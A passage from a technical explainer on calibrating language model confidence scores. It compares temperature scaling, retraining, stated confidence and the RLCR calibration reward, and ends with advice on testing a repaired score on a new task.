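| OLMo-2-7B | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.237 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.245 |

In the later paper, a fitted temperature did about as well as retraining had in the earlier one. Retraining in the later paper raised the accuracy of all four models but left them badly overconfident. The papers' question sets and other settings also differed, so the learning rate may not be the only cause of the different retraining results. Still, retraining has no clear advantage over a well-fitted temperature on familiar questions. On ARC-Challenge, where Xiao and colleagues tested transfer, the temperature did slightly better for two of the four models and retraining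 did much better for the other two.

Jin and colleagues propose another kind of retraining that raises the entropy of a model's predictions while keeping its training loss low. After training on Alpaca alone, all four models were better calibrated on exam questions. However, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and its ECE over three runs averaged 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121. The team also appears to have chosen the training settings based on ECE on the same exam questions, which would be impossible for a task without labels.

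### Confidence stated in words

A user can also ask a model how sure it is. Suppose it answers "Regina" and adds "60%". The token probability of "Regina" is the chance that the model writes that name, while the "60%" is more text, generated from its own token probabilities. A model may therefore write "Regina" almost every time and still follow it with "60%".

The two figures also draw on partly different information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal state just after its answer explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities explained.

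*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) popularized improving calibration by asking the model to state its confidence. The paper found that this often halved the ECE of models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. On the science questions in SciQ, GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.201 when the prompt asked for one guess, and to 0.056 when it asked for four guesses with a probability for each. Considering alternatives seems to reduce overconfidence, as it does in people. Claude 1 benefited less, and with one guess its ECE on SciQ rose from 0.216 to 0.265.

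For comparison, the team drew ten answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer. It did not use token probabilities, which many companies did not provide at the time.

Later tests on newer models are less favourable to stated confidence. In Luo and colleagues' MMLU tests, its ECE was much higher than that of token probability for Yi-1.5-34B-Chat (27.2% against 16.2%) and slightly lower for Llama-3-70B-Instruct (11.2% against 12.9%). *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.783 for Gemma-3-4B's stated confidence and 0.497 for its token probability. The model answered only 16% of the questions correctly, so if it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 0.94. Kim and Kang add that the choice of measurement can change which kind of confidence looks better, even for identical answers.

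### Rewarding accurate stated confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer and then states a confidence $q$. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

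Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

and its slope with respect to $q$ is $2(p - q)$, so the best confidence to state is $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. With $p = 0.6$, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 0.99 earns about 0.21.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the squared penalty, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and receive no penalty. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one would bring back this problem, because an answer with an even chance of being right would score $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberate error would score zero.

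The team trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR, which rewards only correct answers.

| Confidence score | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six new datasets | AUROC, six new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, base model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, after RLVR | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
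| Token probability, after RLVR | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model's ECE was just 0.09 even when it was told to skip that analysis.

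The token probabilities were all close to 1, as they usually are after step-by-step reasoning. But on HotpotQA, their small differences ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. The probabilities were poorly scaled but informative, so a correction fitted to labels could have made use of them. On the new datasets, RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers better.

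An ECE of 0.21 on new tasks is still high. When the RLCR model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its stated confidences summed to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on other tasks. Ma and colleagues, who showed that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict, have since proposed a variant. According to *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), this variant uses the accuracy reward to update the reasoning tokens and the calibration reward to update the confidence tokens.

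RLCR's reward depends on both the model's confidence and whether its answer was right, a kind of training signal that RLHF and DPO lack. But that confidence is a number the model writes out, and the reward does not require the token probability of the answer to become calibrated.

### Access to token probabilities

Most of these repairs require token probabilities, which anyone can compute for a model with downloadable weights. For closed models, access depends on the company's interface. Luo and colleagues obtained option probabilities for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 through such interfaces in 2025. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) states that closed models frequently return probabilities for the chosen token and its leading alternatives, but it relies on a 2023 paper, which is weak evidence about the newest models. Developers should therefore check the documentation for the exact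 model and version.

Developers can often use temperature scaling on multiple-choice questions without full access to the logits. Interfaces usually return log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by a constant that cancels when the developer normalizes over the answer options. Temperature scaling therefore gives the same result with either, provided the interface returns a value for every option.

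If an interface returns only text, repeated sampling can roughly estimate the same probabilities. For a true probability of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.09 with ten samples and 0.04 with 50. Neither sample size is large enough to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999. If the model reasons before answering, sampling instead measures agreement between chains of reasoning.

### Testing a repaired score on a new task

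Given the transfer results, a developer cannot safely assume that a repair will work on a new task. Testing it requires labelled questions from that task that were not used to choose the temperature, the prompt or the training settings. A sample of 400 questions is enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about four percentage points, which would reveal an average overconfidence of 0.15 but not rule out one of 0.02.

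A low ECE does not show that the repaired confidence score is useful, because giving every answer the same confidence can also produce a low ECE. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a constant confidence of 0.80 has a Brier score of 0.16. The repaired score is more useful than this constant only if its Brier score is lower. Its AUROC directly measures how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

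An average can also hide groups of questions on which the repair fails. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on a version of MMLU in African languages. The two were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561 and token probability 0.429. A test in English alone would have missed the difference. After a DACA repair, the questions on which the two models disagree are worth checking separately, because DACA leaves them out of the fitting.

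If software will accept answers above a confidence threshold, the developer should choose the threshold using half of the labelled questions, then count the errors above it in the other half. Both steps have to use the same prompt as the software, because confidence depends on the prompt's wording.
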